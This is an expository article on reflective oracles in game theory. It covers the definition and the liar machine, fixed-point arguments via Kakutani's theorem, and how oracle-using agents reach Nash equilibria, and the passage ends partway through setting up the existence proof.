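# Reflective Oracles in Game Theory: Why They Exist and How They Are Constructed

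## Players who predict each other, and what a reflective oracle is

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the same device. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than a chosen number p between 0 and 1. The oracle answers 1 (yes) when the probability is above p and 0 (no) when it is below. When the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random. No such oracle could exist if it were not allowed to randomise, because a program could query it about its own output and then do the opposite.

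Reflective oracles belong mainly to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses them to describe players who are ordinary programs but reason perfectly about one another. The paper shows that such players reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The proof that these oracles exist uses the same kind of fixed-point theorem as the proof that equilibria exist.

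### Matching pennies between programs

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues take both players to be Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, with unlimited time and memory. Each machine has the other's complete source code. This is logically possible because, by a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text (a trick called quining), and can also write two programs that have access to each other's text.

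If two programs try to predict each other by running each other, neither ever makes a move. Program A starts by simulating program B, but B starts by simulating A, so the simulated B must simulate another A, which must simulate another B, and this nesting never ends. More computing power therefore does not help. A could stop the simulation at some depth, but its prediction would then depend on a guess about the innermost program.

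No method of prediction can avoid this loop if the players are deterministic. A program without randomness either definitely plays heads or definitely plays tails. Suppose the first player plays heads. The second player foresees this and plays tails, but the first player foresees that and also plays tails, which contradicts the supposition. A similar contradiction arises for each of the four possible pairs of moves, because one player always loses and would have switched after a correct prediction.

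The game theorist Ken Binmore described the difficulty in similar terms in 1987, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He wrote that a universal Turing machine can work out what an opposing machine will do, but cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

In computability theory, the standard way to give programs extra power is to attach an oracle, a black box that answers in a single step questions that no program can settle. The best-known example is the halting oracle, which takes the code of any ordinary program and reports whether that program eventually stops. A player with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program B. For example, to learn whether B outputs heads, the player can ask whether the program "run B, and stop only if it outputs heads" ever stops. But a player with a halting oracle is no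 longer an ordinary program, so if the opponent has one too, the oracle does not cover the opponent. A stronger oracle can cover machines that use the halting oracle, but it does not cover players who use the stronger oracle itself, and the same problem recurs at every level above.

The players need an oracle that can answer questions about machines that use the oracle itself. If its answers are deterministic, the old contradiction returns. Benya Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014) describes a machine that asks such an oracle whether the machine itself will output heads or tails, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, so either answer is false.

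### Mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

Game theory resolves the circle in matching pennies by letting players randomize, and reflective oracles use the same approach. A pure strategy is a single action played with certainty, while a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. Each player in matching pennies has two actions, so one number describes a mixed strategy. Let a be the probability that the first player plays heads, and b the probability that the second player does. The two choose independently. A list of mixed strategies, one for each player, is a mixed-strategy profile, and the set of all such profiles is the game's strategy space. For matching pennies, the strategy space is the square of points (a, b) with both numbers between 0 and 1.

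A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. The first player wins with probability b by playing heads and with probability 1 − b by playing tails. Heads is therefore the only best response when b is above 1/2, and tails is the only one when b is below 1/2. At b = 1/2, heads, tails and every mixture of them are best responses. The second player wants the coins to differ, so tails is the only best response when a is above 1/2, and heads is the only one when a is below 1/2. At a = 1/2, every strategy is a best response for the second player.

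In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. If b were above 1/2, a would have to be 1, which would force b to be 0. If b were below 1/2, a would have to be 0, which would force b to be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so b must equal 1/2, and the same reasoning shows that a is 1/2. At this equilibrium, neither player gains anything by knowing the other's strategy. Players can therefore predict each other perfectly and still choose freely, provided they predict probabilities.

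Fallenstein and colleagues consider this solution incomplete. Classical game theory requires an explicit list of the players and treats them as a special sort of object, although real players are physical things like rocks and clouds. It also doesn't explain how a player, considered as a computation, arrives at the right probabilities. The researchers wanted a player to treat an opponent as one more part of the environment, and the oracle they defined for this purpose supplies both the forecasts and the randomness.

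### The definition

A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine with two extra instructions. It can flip a coin with any rational probability of heads, and it can call an oracle O, whose answers may be random. The same machine may behave differently with different oracles, so its output probabilities are defined only once O is specified.

A query is a pair (M, p). M is a probabilistic oracle machine that, when run with O, halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1, and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The query asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. Write O(M, p) for the answer. An oracle is reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every query:

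- If M, run with O, outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with probability 1.
- If M, run with O, outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with probability 1.

When M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1. An oracle is reflective on a set R of queries if the two conditions hold for every query in R, whether or not they hold for other queries.

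If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, a reflective oracle answers 1 to the query with p = 0.6 and 0 to the query with p = 0.8. At p = 0.7 it may give either answer, possibly at random. A program can therefore find another program's output probability to any accuracy by binary search, asking about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this search succeeds even if one of its queries hits the exact probability. A random answer there may send the search to either side, but every later answer moves it back toward that probability.

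The machine in this example doesn't use the oracle, so the conditions are easy to meet. In general, O appears on both sides of each condition. Its answers help determine what M does, which in turn determines which answers are correct. The conditions can therefore be used to check a finished oracle, but they don't give a procedure for working out its answers one after another. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that at least one oracle meets the conditions for all queries at once, which isn't obvious from the conditions themselves.

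Separate calls to the oracle are independent random events, even when they make the same query, so one number per query, the probability that O(M, p) = 1, describes an oracle completely. If the oracle instead drew one random answer per query and repeated it to everyone who asked, a player in matching pennies who chose its move with a single call would be exposed. The opponent could make the same call, learn the move and win every time. With independent calls, the opponent learns only the probabilities, as in classical game theory.

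Later papers have kept these features. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses fresh randomness for each call and lets the oracle randomize only at the boundary. Its queries have a third component, a string that the machine receives as input. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) also includes an input, but it changes the wording of the second condition so that the oracle must answer 0 if the machine outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. This wording is equivalent to the original for machines that halt with probability 1, and it also makes sense for machines that may run forever.

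### The liar machine

The standard test of the definition is a program designed to make the oracle's forecast wrong. Let M be the machine that obtains its own source code by quining, calls the oracle on the query (M, 1/2), and outputs the opposite of the answer, so that M = 1 − O(M, 1/2). The oracle's answer is, in effect, a forecast of M's more probable output.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, and there are three cases.

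- If x is less than 1/2, then M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The first condition requires x = 1, which contradicts the assumption.
- If x is greater than 1/2, then M outputs 1 with probability less than 1/2. The second condition requires x = 0, again a contradiction.
- If x equals 1/2, then M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Neither condition applies, and nothing goes wrong.

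A reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Leike and colleagues stress that this holds for all reflective oracles, so it follows from the definition. The definition permits any answer at the boundary, but only one value of x puts M on the boundary. Matching pennies has the same structure: at equilibrium the first player is indifferent and could play any mixture without loss, but only the even mixture keeps the second player indifferent.

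The number 1/2 comes from the threshold in the query. A liar that uses a different threshold p in its query forces the oracle to answer 1 with probability 1 − p. With p = 0.9, the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.1, so the liar outputs 1 with probability 0.9.

A more elaborate liar calls the oracle twice on (M, 1/2) and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. Because the calls are independent, it outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)². By the same three-case argument, this probability must equal 1/2, so x = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. An oracle's answer probabilities can therefore be irrational even though the machines use only rational thresholds and coins with rational biases.

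### Fixed points and Kakutani's theorem

The liar machine example involves only one query, but a reflective oracle must answer infinitely many, and many of them depend on one another, so we can't work through them case by case. The general method is to restate the problem as a search for a fixed point of a function f, which is a point x with f(x) = x. For example, when a disc turns about its centre, the centre is a fixed point.

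In the liar's case, if the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the two conditions permit a set of answer probabilities, F(x). This set contains only 1 when x is below 1/2, only 0 when x is above 1/2, and every number from 0 to 1 when x is 1/2. An answer probability x is consistent when it belongs to F(x).

A correspondence is a map F that assigns a set of points to each point. For example, a rule could assign each house in a town the postbox or postboxes nearest to it, so that a house halfway between two gets both. A player's best responses also form a correspondence, because several responses can tie for best. A fixed point of F is a point x that belongs to F(x).

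Three further terms describe when a fixed point must exist.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. A disc is convex, but a ring is not. A quarter turn about the ring's centre moves every point of the ring, because the turn leaves only the centre in place, and the centre is in the hole.

A set in Euclidean space is compact if it is bounded and closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary. Sadler, in lecture slides for an MIT course on networks, equivalently describes a compact set as one in which every infinite sequence has a convergent subsequence. The interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints is compact. If 0 is removed, the function that halves every number has no fixed point, because it moves every number toward the missing endpoint.

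A correspondence F has a closed graph if the limit of any convergent sequence of point-and-response pairs is also such a pair. That is, if xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y, and each yₙ belongs to F(xₙ), then y belongs to F(x).

In 1941, Shizuo Kakutani proved the theorem that connects these notions. Let S be a non-empty, compact, convex subset of a Euclidean space, and let F be a correspondence that assigns to each point of S a non-empty convex subset of S. If F has a closed graph, then some point x of S belongs to F(x).

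The liar's correspondence meets every requirement. Its graph runs along the top of a square from the left edge to the middle, drops vertically to the bottom, and continues to the right edge. The diagonal, where the answer equals the starting value, crosses the vertical stretch at 1/2, which is the fixed point. If the oracle could not randomize, the only permitted answers at x = 1/2 would be 0 and 1. The graph would still be closed, but its value at 1/2 would be two separate points, which do not form a convex set, and the diagonal would pass between them without meeting the graph. Allowing only the answer 0 at that point would restore convexity, but the graph would no longer be closed, and there would still be no fixed point. To satisfy both conditions, the oracle must be free to answer with any probability at the boundary.

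The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there can be several. For example, if the machine M repeats the oracle's answer to (M, 1/2) instead of reversing it, x = 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent.

For games, S is the strategy space and F maps each strategy profile to the set of best-response profiles. The values of F are convex because a mixture of two best responses is itself a best response. In matching pennies, the two players' best responses form two stepped lines across the square that cross only at its centre. Kakutani used his theorem to derive the minimax theorem for finite games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as Glicksberg (1952) recounts. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. L. E. J. Brouwer's older fixed-point theorem covers continuous functions, so it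 does not apply directly to best responses, which jump from one action to another as the opponent's probabilities pass a threshold. A full reflective oracle needs one coordinate for each of infinitely many queries, so proving that it exists requires the extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces that Glicksberg and Ky Fan each published in 1952.

### Origin

The idea was discussed in conversations and forum posts before it became a paper. In November 2014 Fallenstein proposed a version in terms of logic on a forum for AI alignment research. It used a function that takes two sentences in the language of set theory. The sentences must meet a topological condition, part of which is that they are never both true. The function returns 0 if the first sentence is true, 1 if the second is true, and an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 if neither is. In a comment on the post, Paul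 Christiano suggested that computer scientists would find the idea easier to follow with Turing machines in place of sentences. He said he had discussed such a construction with Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Fallenstein soon rewrote the construction for machines. According to *Forum Digest* (Taylor, posting as jessicata, 2015), the oracle in this first machine version always answered 0 about a program that might fail to halt under some oracle. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, January 2015) dropped that rule and extended the queries to programs that output a stream of bits. In that post, an answer of 1 means that the threshold exceeds the probability, which is the reverse of the later convention. Later that year, the paper by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano returned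 to programs with a single output bit and gave the two conditions in the form stated above, along with the theorem that connects them to Nash equilibria.

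## How players who share an oracle come to play a Nash equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues begin with a single agent that uses the oracle's forecasts to make decisions, and they treat it as part of its world. A world is a program W that simulates an environment and returns a description of what happened. The agent is a smaller program A, which W runs when the agent has to choose. Both are probabilistic oracle machines with the same oracle O, so the construction assumes that such a machine can compute the laws of physics. If the agent is unsure which world it inhabits, W draws one of the candidate worlds at random, using the probabilities the agent assigns them, and then runs it.

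In the paper's simplest example, the agent is a program A that receives $20 if it outputs 0 and $15 if it outputs 1. The task is to write A so that it collects the $20 and also chooses well when the world contains other agents like itself.

### Choosing by causal consequences

An agent that compares its actions has to evaluate some that it will not take. Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause. A robot, for instance, could simulate its environment twice, replacing the output signal of its decision-making component with 0 the first time and 1 the second. W(a) is the program that describes what would happen if the action a replaced A's output. The only formal requirement is that W(a) agree with W when a is the action that A actually outputs.

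The main rival to causal decision theory is evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that one had taken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who are isolated from each other and can each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Because the twins think alike, one twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates too, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because one twin's cooperation does not cause the other's.

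### The agent as a single oracle call

Let u be a utility function that assigns each outcome a rational number between 0 and 1, and let U(0) and U(1) be the expected utilities of W(0) and W(1). A causal agent must output 1 if U(1) is larger and 0 if U(0) is larger. If they are equal, it may output either or randomize. The agent cannot safely estimate these utilities by running W(0) and W(1) many times, because if a second agent did the same, the two could simulate each other endlessly.

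A reflective oracle can make the comparison without this loop, but it only answers questions about the probability that a machine outputs 1. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore encode the difference in expected utility as such a probability. They define a machine E that runs W(0) and W(1) once each, looks up the utilities of the two outcomes, and flips a coin that gives 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

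The difference between the utilities lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving gives a number between 0 and 1. The agent is then

A = O(E, 1/2).

That is, A makes a single oracle call and outputs the answer.

In the example, suppose $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75. Then E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so a reflective oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

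**Theorem.** A maximizes expected utility if and only if O is reflective on the query (E, 1/2).

*Proof.* Averaging the coin's bias over all runs of W(0) and W(1) gives P(E = 1) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2. This is above 1/2 exactly when U(1) > U(0), and below 1/2 exactly when U(1) < U(0). Reflectivity on (E, 1/2) therefore means that O answers 1 with certainty if U(1) > U(0), and 0 with certainty if U(1) < U(0). Since A outputs O's answer, this is the same as the requirement on a causal agent. If U(1) = U(0), then P(E = 1) is exactly 1/2, and both the oracle's definition and the decision rule allow any answer. ∎

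E takes one random sample of each outcome instead of computing U(0) and U(1). A single run of E gives little information about which action is better, but this is enough because the oracle's answer depends on the probability of E's output over all its possible runs.

### Several agents in one world

The same construction allows W to contain n agents, A₁ to Aₙ, each with its own utility function uᵢ. Let F be the part of the world that takes their actions and returns an outcome, so that W = F(A₁, …, Aₙ). For agent i, let Wᵢ(a) be the program that runs F with the action a in place of Aᵢ's output and leaves every other agent's program unchanged. As before, Eᵢ flips a coin with bias (uᵢ(Wᵢ(1)) − uᵢ(Wᵢ(0)) + 1)/2, and Aᵢ = O(Eᵢ, 1/2).

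These programs refer to one another in a circle. E₁ runs A₂, A₂'s query contains the code of E₂, and E₂ runs A₁. Kleene's theorem allows programs to contain one another's code in this way. The circle does not lead to endless simulation, because when E₁ runs A₂, A₂ makes one oracle call and stops.

The actions and utilities define an ordinary game. Player i's payoff for a list of actions (a₁, …, aₙ) is the expected value of uᵢ when F runs on that list. Let sᵢ be the probability that Aᵢ outputs 1, which is also the probability that O answers 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2).

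**Theorem.** The profile (s₁, …, sₙ) is a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if O is reflective on all the queries (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2).

*Proof.* Take any player i. Separate oracle calls are independent, so when Wᵢ(a) runs, the other agents' outputs are independent random choices with probabilities sⱼ. The expected utility of Wᵢ(a) is therefore player i's expected payoff for playing a against the others' mixed strategies. By the theorem for one agent, O is reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2) exactly when Aᵢ gives positive probability only to actions that maximize this payoff. This makes sᵢ a best response. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when O is reflective on all n queries. ∎

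If F returns the list of actions, the theorem covers any game with rational payoffs in which all players choose once, at the same time, because rescaling the payoffs to fit between 0 and 1 does not change anyone's preferences. Every reflective oracle therefore makes the agents play some equilibrium of the game. Every equilibrium also comes from some reflective oracle, but proving this requires also showing that the n equilibrium probabilities extend to consistent answers for all other queries. F may also call the oracle, in which case the payoffs depend on O and the theorem applies to the game that O defines.

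### Matching pennies and a coordination game

In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails, and let a win have utility 1 and a loss utility 0. Player 1 wins when the coins match. Heads therefore gives player 1 an expected utility of s₂, and tails gives 1 − s₂, so

P(E₁ = 1) = (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1) / 2 = s₂.

Player 2 wins when the coins differ. Heads gives player 2 an expected utility of 1 − s₁, and tails gives s₁, so

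P(E₂ = 1) = ((1 − s₁) − s₁ + 1) / 2 = 1 − s₁.

Reflectivity on these two queries gives exactly the best-response rules of matching pennies: s₁ must be 1 when s₂ is above 1/2 and 0 when s₂ is below, while s₂ must be 0 when s₁ is above 1/2 and 1 when s₁ is below. The only solution is therefore the game's equilibrium, (1/2, 1/2). The two programs together behave like a liar machine, since E₁ outputs 1 as often as player 2 plays heads, and E₂ outputs 1 as often as player 1 plays tails.

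In a coordination game, both players win if their choices match and lose if they differ. Player 1's calculation is unchanged, so P(E₁ = 1) = s₂, but now P(E₂ = 1) = s₁. If s₂ is above 1/2, then s₁ must be 1, which requires s₂ = 1. If s₂ is below 1/2, both probabilities must be 0. If s₂ is 1/2, then s₁ must also be 1/2, because any other value would force s₂ to be 0 or 1. The solutions are therefore (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1/2, 1/2).

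The players always win at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but only half the time at (1/2, 1/2). All three solutions satisfy the oracle's conditions, so the agents' play depends on which reflective oracle they have.

Both calculations rely on independent oracle calls. In May 2015, Jessica Taylor and five others went through the paper at a Stanford workshop. Their *MIRIx Stanford report* describes an oracle without this property, which draws its whole table of answers at random, once, so that different answers can be correlated. The same agents then reach what the report calls a joint Nash equilibrium, in which each action that a player might take is a best response to the overall distribution of the others' actions, but the players' actions may be correlated. In matching pennies, this permits an outcome in which both coins show heads half the time and both show tails the other half, so player 2 loses every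 time. Each player is still indifferent between heads and tails by causal reasoning, because the opponent plays heads with probability 1/2.

### More than two actions

An agent with k > 2 actions can compare them one at a time, starting with action 0 as its candidate. To compare the candidate c with the next action b, it queries the oracle, with threshold 1/2, about a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u(W(b)) − u(W(c)) + 1)/2. If the oracle answers 1, b becomes the candidate; otherwise, c remains. After k − 1 calls, the agent outputs the last candidate. A reflective oracle never answers in favour of a strictly worse action, so after each comparison the candidate is at least as good as every action considered so far.

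The agent can still produce any mixture of tied actions. In the equilibrium of rock, paper, scissors, each player chooses each action with probability 1/3, and all three actions are equally good against this opponent. The oracle can produce this mixture by answering in favour of paper over rock with probability 1/2, and then in favour of scissors over the winner of that comparison with probability 1/3. Rock and paper are then each chosen with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

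Fallenstein and colleagues remark that extra actions do not substantially change the analysis, but the equivalence does become slightly weaker. A reflective oracle still always leads to an equilibrium, but the agents can also be in equilibrium when the oracle is not reflective on every comparison. For example, if actions 0 and 1 are both worse than action 2, a wrong answer when comparing 0 with 1 does not affect the agent's final choice.

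### Self-ratification

At the equilibrium of matching pennies, both players are indifferent between heads and tails, so why they should mix evenly needs explaining. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their conditions to self-ratification, which James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss as a justification for mixed equilibria within causal decision theory. An action is self-ratifying if it has the highest causal expected utility once the agent has updated on the evidence that it performs that action. If the players predict each other accurately, player 1 playing heads is evidence that player 2 predicted heads and played tails, so player 1 would have preferred tails. Tails fails in the same way. A coin flip is self-ratifying, because learning that it is flipping a coin gives player 1 no reason to prefer either side.

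The idea of a self-ratifying choice comes from Richard Jeffrey, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to a problem with one decision-maker. A man can spend the night in Damascus or in Aleppo, and Death, who is good at predicting him, will be waiting in one of the two cities. Whichever city he chooses, his choice is evidence that he would be safer in the other. If he can flip a coin that Death cannot predict, flipping it is self-ratifying. In matching pennies, the two players' self-ratifying coin flips together form the Nash equilibrium.

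Gibbard describes a weakness in this justification in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992). The even mixture is the only strategy that is optimal for a player who expects to play it, but that player would do equally well with any other strategy. Gibbard finds this strange and does not claim to resolve it. With an oracle, the condition on player 2's query fixes s₁ at 1/2. A₁ only outputs the oracle's answer, so it does not choose the even mixture.

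Gibbard tentatively suggests that the players may not need to randomize. Each could play a pure strategy, as long as the other is unsure which one and assigns the equilibrium probabilities to the possible strategies. Agents with a reflective oracle do not have this option, because player 1's forecast uses the same probability that governs A₂'s behaviour.

### Are players still special?

Fallenstein and colleagues claim that their result gives game theory a foundation in which players are not special. This is true of an agent's fellow players, because the recipe for Eᵢ is the same whether the rest of the world contains rational opponents, simple machines or only weather. If player 2 in matching pennies is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, then P(E₁ = 1) = 0.7 and player 1 plays heads. The players reach an equilibrium only when the others are also agents of this kind.

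Mixed strategies do not require an opponent either. Gibbard imagines that smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and that the same gene makes people reckless enough to smoke, so people who are more likely to smoke are also more likely to have the gene. In a simple oracle-machine version, the agent A smokes with probability x, and the world program gives it the gene exactly when a second, independent run of A outputs "smoke", so the agent also has the gene with probability x. Smoking has utility 1 without the gene and 0 with it, and abstaining has utility 0.9. The expected utility of smoking is therefore 1 − x, and the agent is indifferent only at x = 0.1. If x were lower, smoking would be strictly better and the oracle would have to answer "smoke" with certainty, making x equal to 1. If x were higher, the oracle would have to answer "abstain" with certainty, making x equal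 to 0. A reflective oracle must therefore answer "smoke" with probability exactly 0.1. Gibbard concludes that the important distinction is whether an action is evidence about something it cannot affect, regardless of whether another rational agent is involved.

The construction still assumes that all the players use the same oracle. In the coordination game, suppose player 1's reflective oracle produces (1, 1) and player 2's produces (0, 0). Player 1 then plays heads, player 2 plays tails, and both lose. Each oracle is reflective for machines that use it, but it doesn't predict what a machine using the other oracle will do. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a reflective oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about one another. Classical game theory likewise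 has to assume that players have some reason to expect the same equilibrium, which the shared oracle provides here.

The worlds W(0) and W(1) must also halt with probability 1 and return an outcome to which u assigns a value. Agents that make a single oracle call always meet this condition, but a player who tries to predict others by running them may not. Fallenstein and colleagues also state conditions for machines that may run forever. Under those conditions, however, if E never halts, the oracle may give any answer to (E, 1/2), so the agent's choice may be unrelated to its utilities.

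The most substantial assumption is the program W(a), which gives the outcome of each action the agent could take. W(a) must agree with W at the agent's actual output, but different versions of W(a) can meet this requirement. Suppose two copies of the same program play the prisoner's dilemma, where output 1 means cooperate. Each gets utility 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If W(a) replaces only one copy's output, cooperating lowers that copy's utility by 1/3 whatever the other does, so P(E = 1) = (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. The oracle returns 0, and both copies defect. If W(a) replaces both outputs, cooperating raises each copy's utility from 1/3 to 2/3, so P(E = 1) = 2/3 and both copies cooperate. Both versions agree with W at the actual output, but only the one that replaces a single copy's output fits the n-player theorem.

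The Nash result therefore depends on the causal reading as well as on the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses reflective oracles, but its agents predict their own actions along with everything else and treat those actions as evidence about similar agents. Such agents can cooperate with a copy of themselves. They converge approximately to the paper's "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with that of others. The two kinds of reasoning sometimes agree. The *MIRIx Stanford report* points out that players' actions in a Nash equilibrium are independent, so a player who already knows the equilibrium probabilities learns nothing about the others from its own action.

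The forum post *reflective oracles and superationality*, which grew out of an exchange with Taylor, informally sketches another decision rule. Each program uses the oracle to estimate its own output probabilities and its opponent's. If a small shift by both players would benefit both, the program makes its own part of the shift with a small probability. A pair of strategies that allows such a shift is unstable, because the program would then behave differently from the oracle's forecast. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only nearly Pareto-optimal outcomes, where Pareto optimal means that neither player could gain without the other losing. The simplest version is easy to exploit, since it must cooperate with an opponent who always defects. A more careful version defects whenever its expected payoff would fall below the payoff from mutual defection, and it still reaches a nearly Pareto-optimal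 outcome against a copy of itself. But if both programs require too large a share of the gains, they both defect.

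## Why one oracle can answer for every machine at once

The results about agents assume that a reflective oracle exists. The right answer to one query can depend on the answers to infinitely many others, since a machine may flip coins to decide which question to ask. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that consistent answer probabilities exist for all queries at once. They treat each oracle as a point in an infinite-dimensional space, define which points are acceptable responses to each point, and apply the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

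### Machines that may never halt

The two conditions in the definition apply only to machines that halt with probability 1. But whether a machine halts can depend on the oracle's answers, so we cannot identify the halting machines before we have an oracle. The proof must therefore cover every machine M and every rational p between 0 and 1, using conditions that also make sense for machines that run forever.

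The original conditions fail when applied to all machines. Let L be a machine that calls the oracle on (L, 1/2) repeatedly until the oracle answers 0, then outputs 1. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query.

- If x is less than 1, then L gets a 0 sooner or later with probability 1, so it outputs 1 with probability 1. This is above 1/2, so the oracle must answer 1 with certainty, which contradicts the assumption.
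- If x equals 1, then L never gets a 0 and never outputs anything. It outputs 1 with probability 0, which is below 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0 with certainty, again a contradiction.

Randomizing let the oracle answer consistently about the liar machine, but it doesn't help here, because no value of x makes L output 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

Fallenstein and colleagues therefore weaken the condition for the answer 0. Their amended conditions are:

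- If P(M = 1) > p, the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
- If P(M ≠ 0) < p, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

The event M ≠ 0 includes every run that does not output 0, even a run that never ends. For a machine that always outputs 0 or 1, P(M ≠ 0) equals P(M = 1), so the conditions are the same as the original ones. For L, the value x = 1 is now consistent. The oracle always answers 1 about L, and L never produces any output, so P(L ≠ 0) = 1 and no condition requires the oracle to answer 0.

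### Why the weaker condition survives limits

The trouble with L is that P(L = 1) is discontinuous in x. The probability that L has output 1 within n calls is 1 − xⁿ. For a fixed n, this is a polynomial in x, so it is continuous. As n grows, it approaches 1 for every x below 1 but stays at 0 when x = 1. P(L = 1) therefore equals 1 for every x below 1 and drops to 0 at x = 1.

A coin flip or an oracle call has two possible results, so any machine M has at most 2ᵀ different runs of T steps, and these runs contain finitely many oracle calls. The probability that M outputs 1 within T steps is therefore a polynomial in finitely many of the oracle's answer probabilities, like (1 − x)² for the liar that calls the oracle twice. P(M = 1) is the supremum, or least upper bound, of these polynomials over all T.

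A supremum of continuous functions is lower semicontinuous, so it can drop suddenly at a point but cannot rise suddenly there. If P(M = 1) > p for some oracle, then one of the polynomials exceeds p for that oracle. The inequality therefore also holds for every oracle whose answers to finitely many queries are close enough to those of the first.

The same argument applies to P(M = 0). Since P(M ≠ 0) is 1 − P(M = 0), it is upper semicontinuous, so it can jump up at a point but not down. If P(M ≠ 0) < p for one oracle, it is also less than p for all nearby oracles. The amended conditions therefore depend only on inequalities that remain true after a small enough change to the oracle. The inequality P(M = 1) < p can fail after an arbitrarily small change. For L with p = 1/2, it holds at x = 1 but fails at every x below 1.

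If a machine outputs 0 or 1 with probability 1 under every possible oracle, then P(M = 1) and P(M ≠ 0) are the same function. This function is both lower and upper semicontinuous, so it is continuous. L is not such a machine, because it runs forever if the oracle always answers 1. Fallenstein's first machine version of the oracle would therefore answer 0 about L, and L would then output 1 with probability 1.

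### The space of candidate oracles

The proof describes a candidate oracle by a pair of functions:

- **query(M, p)** is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, p).
- **eval(M)** is the candidate's forecast of the probability that M outputs 1.

Both functions take values between 0 and 1, and no condition yet relates them to each other or to what the machines do. For example, a candidate may have eval(M) = 0.9 for a machine that always outputs 0.

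Here M stands for a machine together with the current contents of its tapes, so running M for one step gives another machine N. This lets the proof describe a computation one step at a time, by relating eval(M) to eval(N).

Each machine, together with its tapes, has a finite description, so the machines are countable, meaning they fit in a single infinite list. The rational thresholds are countable too. A candidate is therefore an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one entry for each pair (M, p) and one for each M. The set of all such lists is the oracle space, an infinite-dimensional cube, or countable product of unit intervals.

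The proof gives this space the product topology, in which a sequence of candidates converges if each entry converges (pointwise convergence). The entries may converge at different speeds. One way to measure distance in this topology is to multiply the difference between two candidates' i-th entries by 2⁻ⁱ and add up the results, so entries far down the list count for little.

The oracle space would not be compact if the distance between two lists were the largest difference between their entries. Let cₙ be the list that has 1 as its n-th entry and 0 everywhere else. Any two of these lists would be at distance 1, so no subsequence would converge. In the product topology, the sequence converges to the list of zeros, because each fixed entry is 0 once n is large enough.

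### The rules for an acceptable response

The correspondence f assigns to each candidate (query, eval) a set of responses (query′, eval′), which are themselves candidates. The rules for query′ compare the forecast with the threshold:

- If eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1.
- If eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0.
- If eval(M) = p, then query′(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1.

The rule for eval′(M) depends on the first step that M takes.

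| First step of M | Value of eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| An ordinary computation step that leads to N | eval(N) |
| A coin flip that leads to N with probability r and to N′ otherwise | r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′) |
| Halting with output 1 | 1 |
| Halting with output 0 | 0 |
| Halting with any other output | any number from 0 to 1 |
| An oracle call on (K, p) that leads to N₀ on the answer 0 and to N₁ on the answer 1 | (1 − q) · eval(N₀) + q · eval(N₁), where q = query(K, p) |

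Each eval rule covers only one step of computation, and the formulas in the table are continuous. P(M = 1) can be discontinuous because it depends on all of M's possible runs, however long.

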